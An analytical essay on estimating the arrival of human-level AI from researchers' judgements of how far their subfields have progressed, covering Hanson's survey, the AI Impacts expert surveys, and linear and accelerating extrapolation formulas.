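# Estimating the time to human-level AI from practitioners' judgements of progress and yearly chances

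## The outside view and the question of when human-level AI will arrive

Human-level AI is AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work people do, at least as well as they do. For half a century, forecasters have tried to predict when it will arrive. They usually ask experts to name a year, though some extend the trend in computing power until a machine matches the human brain. In 2012 the economist Robin Hanson suggested asking people who had worked in one subfield of AI for twenty years how much of the distance to human ability their subfield had covered in that time, then assuming that progress would continue at the same rate. Most of the answers he collected implied a wait of centuries.

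Hanson called this an "outside view" calculation, a term from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Kahneman always explained it with the same story.

### The textbook committee

In the 1970s Kahneman persuaded officials at Israel's Ministry of Education that high schools should teach judgment and decision making, and put together a team to write the curriculum and a textbook. As Kahneman tells it in *Beware the ‘inside view’*, after about a year of weekly meetings the team had a detailed outline, a couple of chapters and a few trial lessons. Kahneman then asked everyone to write down, without discussion, how long it would take to get a finished draft to the ministry. The estimates ranged from one and a half to two and a half years.

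Seymour Fox, dean of the Hebrew University's School of Education and an expert on curricula, was a member of the team. Kahneman asked him to think of other teams that had built a curriculum from scratch, and to picture them at the same stage. Fox knew of quite a few, and about 40 percent of them had never finished. As far as he could recall, the rest had all needed another seven to ten years. He thought Kahneman's team was a bit below average compared with those teams.

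The team carried on regardless and finished the book eight years later. By then the ministry had lost its enthusiasm, and no school ever used it.

The numbers barely change from one telling to the next. Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) had already told the story in a management journal, in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*. That passage, reproduced in *Kahneman's Planning Anecdote*, dates the meeting to 1976 and gives the guesses as 18 to 30 months, with the same 40 percent and seven to ten years. But in *A Short Course in Thinking About Thinking*, Kahneman (2007) admitted that he had told the story so often that his memory of the event and his memory of the story had blended.

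The guess of about two years came from what Kahneman and Tversky later named the inside view, which means forecasting from the specific causes and plans of the case at hand. The team knew how many chapters it meant to write and how long the first two had taken. The careful members probably added a few months for safety. But the team left out everything it could not list in advance, which turned out to include divorces, illnesses and trouble coordinating with bureaucracies. Although each of these was unlikely, it was close to certain that something of the kind would happen over several years.

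A forecaster taking the outside view starts by setting the plan aside. The forecaster picks a set of similar past cases, called the reference class, and uses their outcomes as a baseline, then adjusts for whatever is special about the present case. Kahneman gives the example of guessing a woman's height when you know only that she lives in New York City. Your best guess is the average for women in the city. If you then learn that her son is the starting center of his high school basketball team, you adjust your guess upward from that average.

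Kahneman was most struck that Fox had also written down something close to two years. Fox already knew the statistics but didn't use them until somebody asked the right question. Hanson's method depends on a similar hope, that experienced researchers know something about the pace of their field that doesn't show up when you ask them for a date.

With a properly chosen reference class, the outside view gives you a rough range, and sometimes shows that your inside view is far outside it. The story does not prove that outside views are accurate. Kahneman calls the close match between Fox's figures and the eventual eight years a fluke, and says that Fox's informal survey fell short of scientific standards.

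The committee could easily choose a reference class because other people had written curricula, but nobody has built human-level AI, so a forecaster has to decide what else counts as similar. An inside view is easier to produce. In a typical example from Luke Muehlhauser's 2016 study for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, a forecaster reasons that human-level AI seems to need hierarchical planning, long-term memory and a way of combining logical with statistical reasoning, that we are not close to any of these, and that it must therefore be at least twenty years away. Muehlhauser had never seen anyone support such a number with much more than gut feeling, and admitted to reasoning that way too.

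Hanson's calculation may not really be an outside view. It has the advantage of using a track record, where Muehlhauser's example uses a list of missing parts, but the record comes from the same project whose end Hanson wants to date. Kahneman's team also extrapolated from its own early pace. Kahneman counts this as an error, because the first chapters were easier than the later ones and commitment was at its peak. Twenty years of work in a subfield is a much better sample than two chapters, but it is still a sample of the project's own past pace.

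Others use the term "outside view" quite differently. Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, a 2021 report also written for Open Philanthropy, describes its approach as an outside view in Kahneman's sense, but deliberately leaves out estimates of what percentage of the way the field has come. Davidson considers such estimates difficult judgements and wants to work out what one should believe before making them. So two forecasters can both claim to take the outside view while one relies entirely on evidence that the other excludes.

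### What counts as human level

Hanson asks about "human level abilities" in one subfield at a time, such as machine translation or robotic grasping, and lets the researcher decide what that level is. In *AI Progress Estimate*, he later added the condition that the subfield should be the one people had in mind twenty years earlier. Without this condition, researchers could look back and pick an area that happened to progress well, and a survey of such areas would overstate the field's progress. The answers don't give a single date for human-level AI, because estimating one also requires a view on how many subfields have to reach human level.

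The largest surveys of AI researchers ask about the arrival of human-level AI as a single event. These surveys, called the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), were run with the research group AI Impacts in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report the 2023 round, which 2,778 researchers answered, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They define "high-level machine intelligence" as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This is a high bar because it includes manual work and considers price as well as quality. But the machines only have to be feasible, so the definition could be met even if nobody had installed them.

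Davidson uses a somewhat less demanding definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI): a computer program, or a set of them, that can match any human at almost every cognitive task without costing more than the human would. This definition doesn't require physical work such as plumbing, and it excludes a machine that matches a lawyer but costs a thousand times the lawyer's fee.

All of these settings are adjustable. In one version Muehlhauser sketches, a machine must match the median worker in 95 percent of occupations, after at most six months of training, at up to 10,000 times the cost of a human worker. Someone interested in the job market might ask instead for 70 percent of occupations at the same cost as a human worker. Someone worried about losing control of AI might pick a few occupations, such as AI research and computer security, and ignore cost altogether. A definition that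 requires human level in every occupation on a list is met only when a machine reaches it in the last one, and Muehlhauser points out that by then the machine will probably be far beyond human level in many of the others.

ESPAI shows how much this can matter to the date. Grace and colleagues asked when machines would be able to do every *task* and also when they would be able to do every *occupation*. They called the second "full automation of labor", meaning that for any occupation, someone could build machines to do it better and more cheaply than human workers. They got a 50 percent chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations, even though it's hard to see which occupation would be left if machines could do every task. The gap was also more than sixty years in the 2016 and 2022 rounds.

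Grace and colleagues say they don't know why two such similar definitions produced forecasts 69 years apart. One difference they mention is that people who got the occupation question had first estimated when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and had then named a job they expected to be among the last automated. Perhaps thinking about surgeons makes full automation seem harder. With a gap this large, a forecast of "human-level AI" is of very little use without its definition.

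By 2026 some people thought human-level AI had already arrived. Chen, Belkin and colleagues argued this in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), a comment in *Nature*. In September, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said "I do think we're there". The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition or a test.

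Forecasters using a strict definition of AGI gave estimates far from that. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a panel survey from April and May 2026. The survey defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of the human. The median expert forecast was 2050.

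### A date is a spread of probabilities

The year 2050 is one way of summarising a forecast that spreads probability over many dates, including the next few years and the end of the century, and leaves some probability that AGI never arrives. Nobody on that panel believes that AGI will arrive in 2050 in particular.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the experts gave a 25 percent chance of AGI by 2039, 50 percent by 2050 and 75 percent by 2065. The overall chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore roughly 40 percent (80 percent of 50 percent), which is lower than the headline date of 2050 suggests.

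Each person in ESPAI supplied only three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points and then averaged the curves. The averaged curve for high-level machine intelligence reached 10 percent in 2027 and 50 percent in 2047, the date that people usually quote. The results also depended on how the question was framed. Half the respondents received fixed years and filled in probabilities, while the other half received fixed probabilities and filled in years. The first group's curve reached 50 percent after 34 years, and the second group's after 17.

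Three summaries of such a spread come up constantly. The median arrival time is the time by which arrival is as likely as not. The mean arrival time is the average of all the possible arrival times, with each one weighted by its probability. The hazard rate, or chance per year, is the chance that human-level AI arrives in the next year, given that it hasn't arrived yet. (Survey reports also speak of a "median expert", which is a different thing: the person in the middle when you line up everybody's answers in order.)

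A long median or mean time to human-level AI doesn't rule out an early arrival, and arguments about AI timelines often go wrong because the two sides are discussing different quantities. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a 2019 interview, Hanson says that nearly everyone accepts that the median or mean could be long, but that people worry about the chance of an early surprise. He concedes that the progress estimates don't directly address that chance.

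### Hanson's question

In 1983, as a 25-year-old physics student, Hanson read about impressive new AI demonstrations and concluded that machines must be close to out-thinking people. Hanson quit school for Silicon Valley because of that belief, but later wrote in *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, "Needless to say, I was quite wrong." Hanson researched AI for nine years, from about 1984 to 1993, first at Lockheed and then at NASA. Hanson later became an economist at George Mason University, known above all for work on prediction markets, in which people bet on future events and the prices serve as forecasts.

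In 2012, after returning to a conference on uncertainty in AI, a former research specialty, Hanson began asking AI veterans how far their subfield had come in the last twenty years, compared with how far it had to go to reach human-level abilities, and whether progress had sped up. Hanson's own answer for probability-related AI was 5 to 10 percent, with no noticeable acceleration. If that was typical, the field had at least a century to go at current rates, "and maybe a great many centuries".

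This is very hard to reconcile with the dates researchers give when asked. Muehlhauser cites a survey of the hundred most-cited living AI scientists, from the same period as Hanson's first interviews, in which the median date for a 50 percent chance of human-level AI was 2050. AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014) notes the contrast with many other predictions. In the 2019 interview, Hanson agrees that people asked directly give timescales of 40 or 50 years ("Absolutely true"), but questions whether to believe them.

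Hanson thinks researchers' judgements about problems they know well are a better basis for projection than their direct estimates of when human-level AI will arrive. When people think about something distant and abstract, such as "AI in general", they rely on simple theories, neglect messy details and become overconfident. A researcher asked about problems they have worked on for twenty years remembers the obstacles that remain. Hanson also sees the long gap between ESPAI's answers about tasks and about jobs as a sign that the direct estimates are unstable. He acknowledges that the projection holds only while the field continues with similar problems, tools, people and incentives.

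The argument is plausible, but people's inconsistent answers show only that at least one answer is wrong, not which one. Someone who has spent twenty years working on unsolved problems might be well placed to judge how much work remains, or might simply be discouraged.

The bigger survey, ESPAI, also included a progress question modelled on the same idea. When Grace and colleagues extrapolated the 2023 answers in a straight line, the median projection was 19 years to human level in the respondent's own area, slightly less than the 24 years they got by asking for a date. So asking about progress instead of dates can't by itself explain why estimates go from decades to centuries.

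## Asking researchers how far their own subfield has come

Hanson started his survey in 2012 at UAI, the annual conference on uncertainty in AI, and was fairly cheerful about the field. He thought the most impressive demo there was a program that described simple videos in sentences. Human judges had rated 2,247 pairs of a video and a sentence, and found that 27 percent of the sentences were true and 8 percent described something salient in the video. Hanson called this "actually pretty impressive, once you understand just how hard the problem is".

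A few others at the conference with twenty years in the field roughly agreed with Hanson's own guess of 5 to 10 percent. Over the next five years, he put the question to researchers he happened to meet at a Singularity Summit, a conference on artificial general intelligence, a workshop on social computing, and various private events and closed academic meetings. He added each answer to the bottom of the original blog post, the last one in September 2017.

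Each percentage is a share of the distance between the subfield and human-level abilities at the start of the twenty years. An answer of 5 percent in 2012 therefore means that researchers had closed a twentieth of the gap that existed in 1992. The percentage excludes any progress made before 1992, which might have been substantial.

| Year | Who answered | Subfield | Distance covered in 20 years | Change of pace |
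|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Hanson and a few others at UAI | Probability-related AI | 5–10% | None noticed |
| 2012 | Melanie Mitchell | Analogical reasoning | 5% | None noticed |
| 2012 | Murray Shanahan | Knowledge representation | 10% | None noticed |
| 2013 | Wendy Hall | Computer-assisted training | Under 1% | No answer |
| 2013 | Claire Cardie | Natural language processing | 20% | No answer |
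| 2013 | Boi Faltings | Constraint satisfaction | Past human level 20 years earlier | No answer |
| 2014 | Aaron Dollar | Robotic grasping | Under 1% | Faster |
| 2014 | Timothy Meese | Early vision in humans | 5% | Slower |
| 2015 | Francesca Rossi | Constraint reasoning | 10% | Slower |
| 2015 | Margaret Boden | None in particular | 5% | No answer |
| 2015 | David Kelley | Big data analysis | 5% | Faster, in the last 2–3 years only |
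| 2016 | Henry Kautz | Language | 10% | Faster, in the last 5 years |
| 2016 | Henry Kautz | Constraint satisfaction | At human level 20 years earlier, now beyond it | No answer |
| 2016 | Jeff Legault | Robotics | 5% | Faster, in the last 5 years only |
| 2017 | Thore Husfeldt | Explanations that humans can understand | Under 0.5% | No answer |

Apart from constraint satisfaction, only Cardie's answer was above 10 percent.

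Summaries of the survey differ on how many respondents saw progress speeding up. When AI Impacts first wrote it up in December 2014, only Dollar had reported acceleration. AI Impacts later added three more such reports to its table but did not update the summary at the top of the page, which still mentions only Dollar's. In a later AI Impacts write-up, *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI*, four of the nine people who answered saw progress speeding up, three saw no change and two saw it slowing down. The other six gave no answer, or perhaps Hanson never asked them.

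Nobody who answered in 2012 reported acceleration, but Kelley, Kautz and Legault, who answered in 2015 and 2016, all said progress had accelerated within the previous five years. Nine people is a very small sample, but it looks as if researchers in different subfields had noticed the same change, which began between 2011 and 2013, about when deep learning took off. Averaging progress over twenty years mostly hides such a recent change.

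Looking back only twenty years can also hide a slowdown. Hanson saw no acceleration in probability-related AI over the twenty years from 1992, but thought it fair to say that progress had slowed over thirty, because Judea Pearl's 1988 book had been such a big advance.

This is a convenience sample of about fifteen people, and I can think of several ways it might be biased in the same direction. For example, people tend to leave a subfield once machines do its job well, so the researchers still there after twenty years will often be those working on stubborn problems.

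Hanson had also published his own guess, and his suspicion that it was typical, before he spoke to most of the researchers, and he doesn't say whether he mentioned the number when he asked them. Meese studies human vision, so his 5 percent may be about vision science and not about machines. Still, sampling alone seems unlikely to explain why people in robotics, analogical reasoning and knowledge representation all answered 10 percent or less.

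In October 2013, Hanson added a rule that a field should be defined as people conceived it twenty years earlier. This excludes every subfield younger than twenty years, even though those may be where the progress is. AI Impacts makes the related point that some of the subfields needed for human-level AI may not exist yet.

### A percentage of what?

Constraint satisfaction means finding values that meet a set of conditions, as in scheduling classes so that no teacher has to be in two rooms at once. Faltings and Kautz both said machines had reached human level at this twenty years earlier. Rossi, an expert in constraint reasoning, said her field had covered 10 percent of the distance to human level and that progress was slowing.

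They can hardly have disagreed that much about how well the algorithms worked. My best reading of Hanson's brief notes is that they disagreed about the goal.

Faltings and Kautz may have been thinking of problems already written down as constraints, while Rossi may have been thinking of everything a person does with a problem, including working out the constraints.

The answers on language differ less, but they are still awkward to compare. Cardie said 20 percent for the two decades up to 2013. Kautz said 10 percent for the two decades up to 2016, even though he thought progress had recently sped up. Peter Norvig, then a research director at Google, told Hanson in 2014 that he agreed with Cardie, but he described progress task by task. He said speech recognition and machine translation had become usable, deeper question answering still had far to go, and search engines had far surpassed people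 at finding relevant pages. AI Impacts couldn't fit this into its table. Norvig's answer is arguably the most informative, because it separates what machines could do from what they couldn't. A translation program that gives the gist of a web page does most of what a casual reader wants, but perhaps very little of what a professional translator does.

Nobody has a unit for measuring this kind of progress, so each respondent has to invent one. Some might count solved problems. Others might estimate that the remaining work will take another couple of centuries and turn that into "about 10 percent". In that case the percentage is already based on a forecast, and extrapolating from it only recovers that forecast.

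Researchers can also underestimate how much work remains. Second Thoughts' *The AI Progress Paradox*, a 2023 essay, argues that the full size of some problems becomes clear only as people solve parts of them. Its main example is self-driving cars. Until a car can stay in its lane, its engineers can't collect enough miles to learn about windblown trash, and until it can cope with trash, they won't find out how it behaves around fire engines. The essay's author knew of no one who had predicted that people would disable the cars by putting traffic cones on their hoods. Engineers can make very good progress on a problem like this for years while their estimate of the whole job grows almost as fast.

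Suppose a subfield covers 10 units of a distance that everyone believes to be 100, then discovers that the real distance is 200. Its researchers will now say they have come 5 percent of the way instead of 10. Hanson's respondents were looking back, so their answers already account for the difficulties they had discovered by then, but not for those still to come. Later discoveries would make a straight-line projection of the remaining time too short.

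But a goal can also turn out to be closer than researchers thought. Early computer scientists assumed that a machine would have to master thinking in general before it could play chess, but a fairly simple search was enough. Second Thoughts gives the AP Biology exam as a more recent example, since almost everyone would have said a few years earlier that acing it required substantial reasoning. If translation doesn't require full human understanding, a researcher who believes it does will greatly overestimate how far the field still has to go.

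### The question in a large survey

AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) credits Hanson for its version of the question, which is more careful than the original. Respondents first named the AI research area they had worked in longest, and said for how many years. They then considered three points:

- A: the state of the area when they entered it
- B: its state today
- C: the point at which software would show "roughly human level abilities at the tasks studied in this area"

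They gave the distance from A to B as a percentage of the distance from A to C. Finally, they said whether progress had been faster in the first or second half of their time in the area.

This question specifies the goal slightly better than Hanson's did, but it drops two of his conditions. The period is now however long the respondent has worked in the area, and respondents don't have to consider what the area was like at the start. The question also suits some areas badly. Respondents wrote in 42 of the areas, including optimization, manifold learning and learning theory. These are mostly tools or branches of mathematics, and it's hard to say what human-level manifold learning would be.

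For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues wrote to 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015, and 352 (21 percent) responded. Each person received only some of the questions. According to AI Impacts, 111 answered the one about progress. It used 107 of these answers, after dropping people who said their area had already covered 100 percent or more.

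This sample has the opposite problem to Hanson's, because researchers who publish at top machine learning conferences are likely to work on something that is going well. Nobody in the sample named analogical reasoning or knowledge representation. Respondents were also newer to the field than non-respondents, averaging 8.6 years in it against 11.1.

Sixty-seven percent said that progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the field, and 10 percent said the first half. (A table in the same paper gives 65 and 11 percent, with 24 percent seeing no difference.) That is a larger share than Hanson's four out of nine, but the median respondent had been working for only six years, so a typical answer compares about 2010 to 2013 with 2013 to 2016. The result agrees with what Kelley, Kautz and Legault told Hanson about those years, though it doesn't show whether AI had been accelerating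 for decades.

The questionnaire for AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* contains the same questions word for word. The survey received 738 responses, but its results page gives no figures for these questions. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* describes its questions as nearly identical to those of the earlier rounds. Most respondents in 2023 again said that progress had been faster in the second half of their time in their area. Grace and colleagues give the median time in the area as five years. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, ran a fourth round in 2024, and AI Impacts' *FAQ* still listed its results as "coming soon" in October 2025.

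In February 2020 Hanson emailed AI Impacts that he had asked only people with at least twenty years in their field, and suggested applying the same restriction to the 2016 answers. Only eight of the 107 respondents qualified. Their answers implied a wait about four times as long as the whole group's, but still much shorter than the one implied by Hanson's survey.

Hanson was right about the direction, but there are several possible reasons for it. AI Impacts suggests that most of the progress may have been recent, so veterans' averages would include slow years that newcomers never saw. Newcomers may also overrate the progress they have seen. Or people may pick a round percentage without thinking much about how long they have been working. Someone who says 20 percent after four years implies a field moving five times as fast as someone who says 20 percent after twenty, even if both have the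 same vague feeling that their area has made some progress and has a lot left to do. A survey could test this by asking everyone about the same twenty years.

### Do people see obstacles better up close?

Hanson asks about progress instead of dates because of construal-level theory, a psychological theory that people think differently about near and distant things. In the 2019 interview with AI Impacts, he explains it with marriage. When people are asked whether they will have a happy marriage, they say "Sure." A happy marriage is made up of individual weeks, but when people are asked whether their current relationship will work next week, they think of everything they still have to sort out.

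He thinks the same happens with AI. A newcomer looks at AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, and concludes that we are close to human-level AI, but someone who has spent decades in the field can list the simplifying assumptions that made Go easier than most problems.

Hanson's evidence is that researchers give much later dates when asked about jobs. Grace and colleagues found a gap of 69 years in the 2023 round. Hanson remembers the survey as asking when most people would lose their jobs, but it told respondents to ignore adoption. That makes the inconsistency worse, because a delay between inventing the machines and using them can't explain it.

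The theory fits some of this. When respondents named a job that they expected to be among the last to go, computer and mathematical jobs were the most popular category, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77. So AI researchers often expect work like their own to hold out longest, which makes sense if people see obstacles best in the work they know. (It also makes sense if people have a high opinion of their own work.)

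But the occupation answers don't seem to come from clearer thinking. In 2016, according to AI Impacts, the median respondent expected an even chance of automating that last job in 100 years, but of automating all jobs in 90, which is inconsistent because all jobs include the last one. Researchers' answers also conflict when both questions are equally abstract. Those asked when there would be a 50 percent chance of machines doing every task typically said 40 years, while those asked for the chance of it happening within 40 years typically said 30 percent. Differences in interpretation may also explain part of the gap between the answers about tasks and occupations. Grace and colleagues suggest that people may think of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks", or may think about adoption despite the instructions.

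The answers about occupations were also no steadier than those about tasks, though you might expect them to be if the occupations question drew on better knowledge. Between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, the expected date moved 13 years closer for all tasks and 48 years closer for all occupations, which shortened the remaining wait by a little over a third in both cases. The two groups are closer together on early arrival, with a 10 percent chance by 2027 for tasks and by 2037 for occupations.

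The progress question offers a more direct test. If thinking about your own work brings the obstacles to mind, it should produce later dates than a question about AI in general. But in 2016 both approaches pointed to 2056 for the whole group. Comparing the areas people named shows a small effect in Hanson's favour, since those who answered for a narrow area such as robotics implied a wait 12 years longer than those who answered for machine learning as a whole. This comparison needs some caution because AI Impacts counts 69 broad answers and 70 narrow ones, a total of 139, but says it used 107.

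The remaining argument depends on researchers with long experience. Grace and colleagues found in 2016 that senior researchers gave much the same dates for human-level AI as junior ones, and the 2023 round found no significant effect of time in the field either. Senior researchers' answers differ only when the question is about progress. Hanson could say that they are like Seymour Fox on Kahneman's textbook committee, who knew how long other teams had taken but didn't use that knowledge until somebody asked. That may be right, but the evidence is eight people in one survey and about fifteen in the other, and the round-percentage problem could produce the same pattern.

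Hanson's questions also don't match his reason for trusting veterans. In the interview he trusts them because they have seen a wide range of problems and know how much a general intelligence would have to cope with, but in his survey he asks each of them about one subfield. Someone who has worked on robotic grasping for twenty years knows better than almost anyone why grasping is hard, but may know no more than other researchers about whether advances in language or vision will make it easier. AI Impacts adds that human-level performance in a small number of subfields might be enough for people to call the result general intelligence. Forecasting that would require knowing which subfields those are, and a researcher doesn't learn this from twenty years in one of them.

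## Turning fractions of progress into years

Suppose a subfield has covered a fraction f of the distance to human level in n years. Its average speed is f/n of the distance per year, and at that speed the whole distance takes n/f years. Since n of those years have already passed, the time left is

n/f − n = n(1 − f)/f

This is a linear extrapolation, because it assumes that progress will continue at its average speed so far. A researcher who reports 10 percent of the way in twenty years implies a total of 200 years, with 180 left. At 5 percent, the total is 400 years, with 380 left. Hanson's own guess of 5 to 10 percent therefore leaves 180 to 380 years.

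Dividing by a small number magnifies any error in it. At 5 percent, an estimate one percentage point lower adds 100 years to the wait, and one a point higher removes 67. At 50 percent, a one-point change makes a difference of less than a year. Someone who says 5 percent could probably have said 3 or 7, which would imply 647 or 266 years. The results are hardly usable below 1 percent. Husfeldt's "less than 0.5 percent" for explanations that humans can understand implies more than 3,980 years, where 1 percent would have implied 1,980. It's hard to see how anyone could tell half a percent from one percent of a distance that has no unit. So the method is least precise for the low estimates that most of Hanson's respondents gave.

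### The extrapolated waits

In 2020, AI Impacts applied this calculation to both surveys. It measured the time remaining from that year, so it also subtracted the years that had passed since each answer.

| Whose answers | Number of answers | Median wait from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson's sample | About 15 | 372 years |
| 2016 survey, everyone | 107 | 36 years |
| 2016 survey, under 10 years in the field | 69 | 24 years |
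| 2016 survey, at least 10 years | 38 | 86 years |
| 2016 survey, at least 20 years | 8 | 142 years |

The figure of 372 years is less exact than it looks. It comes from a single answer of 5 percent in 2012, which gives 400 years, minus the 20 already spent and the 8 between 2012 and 2020. If you put the fifteen answers in AI Impacts' table in order, with the two for constraint satisfaction first because machines had already reached human level there, the eighth, which is the median, is Melanie Mitchell's 5 percent for analogical reasoning. Four other people said 5 percent, and if any two of those five had said 10 percent instead, the median would have been about 176 years.

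The 36-year wait for all respondents to the 2016 survey ends in 2056, which is also the median date they gave when asked directly. This match could easily be a coincidence. The direct question is about every task people do, while the progress question is about the tasks in one research area. The 36 years also depends on the sample, since a group with more veterans would have produced a longer wait.

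### Why veterans' answers imply longer waits

If progress were steady, respondents' experience would not affect the estimate. In a subfield that covers one unit of distance a year and has 100 units to go, someone who arrived five years ago has seen it cover 5 units out of 105, or about 5 percent. Someone who arrived twenty years ago has seen it cover 20 out of 120, or about 17 percent. Both percentages imply 100 more years. If veterans' answers imply a much longer wait than newcomers' answers, either the speed has changed or some of the answers are wrong.

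AI Impacts offers two explanations: progress has recently accelerated, or newcomers overrate the progress they have seen. Which one is right affects which estimate to use. If the field has sped up and will keep speeding up, even the shorter estimates may be too long. If the recent burst of progress is unusual, the veterans' longer average may be the better guide.

Recent acceleration would have to be extreme to explain the whole gap. The median wait, counted from 2016 when people answered, was 28 years for newcomers and 146 for veterans, so the newcomers had seen progress about five times as fast as the veterans' average. Suppose a typical newcomer had worked for four years and a typical veteran for twenty-two. For both to be right about the same field, about 95 percent of the progress in those twenty-two years must have come in the last four. Somebody in computer vision might have said this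 in 2016, soon after deep learning took over the area, but it is much harder to believe of machine learning in general.

A duller explanation fits the numbers better. Suppose everyone had answered 13 percent, however long they had worked. The time left would then always be 6.7 times the years worked:

| Years worked | Wait implied by 13% | Survey group | Its median wait, counted from 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
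| 4 | 27 years | Under 10 years in the field | 28 years |
| 6 | 40 years | Everyone | 40 years |
| 13 | 87 years | At least 10 years | 90 years |
| 22 | 147 years | At least 20 years | 146 years |

Only the six years comes from the survey, where Grace and colleagues report it as the median. The other three figures are guesses at what was typical of each group, so the close match is partly a result of choosing them well. Still, ordinary assumptions can produce the whole experience effect even if people gave much the same percentage whether they had worked for four years or twenty. If that is what happened, the long waits mostly reflect how long the respondents had been working, and neither the 24-year wait nor the 142-year one is much evidence about AI.

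The 2023 survey allows a rough check on the assumption of steady progress. If progress were steady, the estimated wait should shrink by one year every year. The 2016 answers implied a median wait of 40 years, so the 2023 answers should have implied 33, but they implied 19. The two samples differ, since the later survey drew on six publication venues rather than two conferences, and its typical respondent had a year less experience. Even so, a 21-year drop over seven years does not look like the result of steady progress.

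The true drop may be larger. Grace and colleagues describe their 2023 calculation as time divided by the percentage of progress, multiplied by 100. This gives the total time, n/f, and they don't mention subtracting the years already worked. If they didn't subtract them, a typical respondent with five years in the area would have only about 14 of the 19 years left.

### If the speed keeps growing

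The simplest way to allow for acceleration is to let the speed grow like compound interest. Say the speed is s at the start and grows at a rate g, so that after t years it is s·e^(gt). Adding up the progress from the start until time t gives a distance of

s(e^(gt) − 1)/g

By year n the subfield has covered a fraction f of the full distance, and by some later year T it will have covered all of it. Dividing the distance at n by the distance at T removes s, which nobody knows anyway:

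(e^(gn) − 1)/(e^(gT) − 1) = f

Solving for T gives the total time:

T = ln(1 + (e^(gn) − 1)/f)/g

The time left is T − n. As g shrinks towards zero, T approaches n/f, the linear answer.

Take 5 percent in twenty years, with a speed that doubles every twenty years. Then e^(gn) is 2, and the expression inside the logarithm is 1 + 1/0.05, or 21. The speed has to double about 4.4 times to make the total growth factor 21, which takes 88 years. Twenty of those have passed, so 68 remain. If the speed doubles every ten years instead, about 39 remain. Here are the years left for several answers, all of them for twenty years of work:

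| Distance covered in 20 years | Constant speed | Speed doubles every 40 years | Every 20 years | Every 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,980 | 196 | 113 | 62 |
| 5% | 380 | 109 | 68 | 39 |
| 10% | 180 | 74 | 49 | 30 |
| 20% | 80 | 45 | 32 | 20 |

Even slow acceleration removes most of the centuries from the estimate and makes the exact percentage much less important. At constant speed, an answer of 5 percent implies twice the total time of an answer of 10 percent. If speed doubles every twenty years, the lower answer adds only 19 years. Forecasters would therefore do better to focus on whether the field is speeding up than on whether it has come 5 or 10 percent of the way.

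The surveys measure acceleration very crudely. Hanson asked whether people had noticed any. If the speed doubles every twenty years, a field makes about 41 percent more progress in the second ten years of a twenty-year career than in the first ten. It seems quite possible to miss a difference of that size when looking back over two decades at something nobody can measure. So "no noticeable acceleration" is compatible with estimates of both 380 years and 68 years.

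ESPAI respondents said which half of their time in the area had seen faster progress, but not how much faster. Grace and colleagues report that 56 percent chose the second half in 2022 and 60 percent in 2023, somewhat fewer than in 2016. They conclude that their linear projections should tend to be too long. That is reasonable, but the answers can't be used to choose a column in the table. If the speed of progress doubles every ten years, someone who has worked in an area for five years will have seen only 19 percent more progress in the second half than in the first.

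A persistent slowdown has an even larger effect. Rossi told Hanson that constraint reasoning had come 10 percent of the way to human level in twenty years and that progress was slowing. If its speed fell by more than 10 percent over that time and keeps falling at the same percentage rate, the subfield will never reach human level, because the yearly steps shrink too quickly to add up to the full distance. For Meese's 5 percent, a fall of just over 5 percent would be enough, and nobody could detect a change that small by looking back on a career.

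These results are unstable because they extrapolate far beyond the record. At constant speed, an answer of 5 percent turns twenty years of experience into a 380-year projection. The formula with acceleration has the same weakness, since it assumes that the speed will keep doubling on schedule for decades. But it does show that constant speed is also a strong assumption rather than a neutral default.

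By late 2026, METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, had estimated that one leading AI company, Anthropic, was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. The estimate doesn't measure progress as a share of the distance to human level, so it can't go straight into the formula. But even if every subfield doubled its speed and then held it, the remaining wait for an answer of 5 percent would only halve, from 380 years to 190. The wait falls to 68 or 39 years only if the speed keeps growing. METR also guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration, which is a reason to think that the growth could continue as the AI improves.

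### From many subfields to one date

Each of these calculations gives the time until one subfield reaches human level. To get a date for human-level AI, a forecaster also has to decide which subfields must get there first.

AI Impacts assumes that human-level AI arrives when the median subfield reaches human level. This is convenient, but there's no reason to think that AI would be at human level overall while half of its subfields were still short of it. If every subfield is needed, human-level AI arrives only when the slowest one gets there. In Hanson's sample that is Husfeldt's, which is more than 3,980 years away at constant speed. If a few subfields are enough, the date could be much earlier. Constraint satisfaction is already at human level, and Cardie's answer of 20 percent implies that natural language processing is 80 years away. The choice of rule can therefore change the estimate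 by a factor of fifty, even with the same survey answers.

Waiting for the slowest subfield also makes the estimate depend on the smallest percentage, which people judge least well. Adding subfields to a survey, even ones that turn out to be unimportant, can push the date back but never bring it forward.

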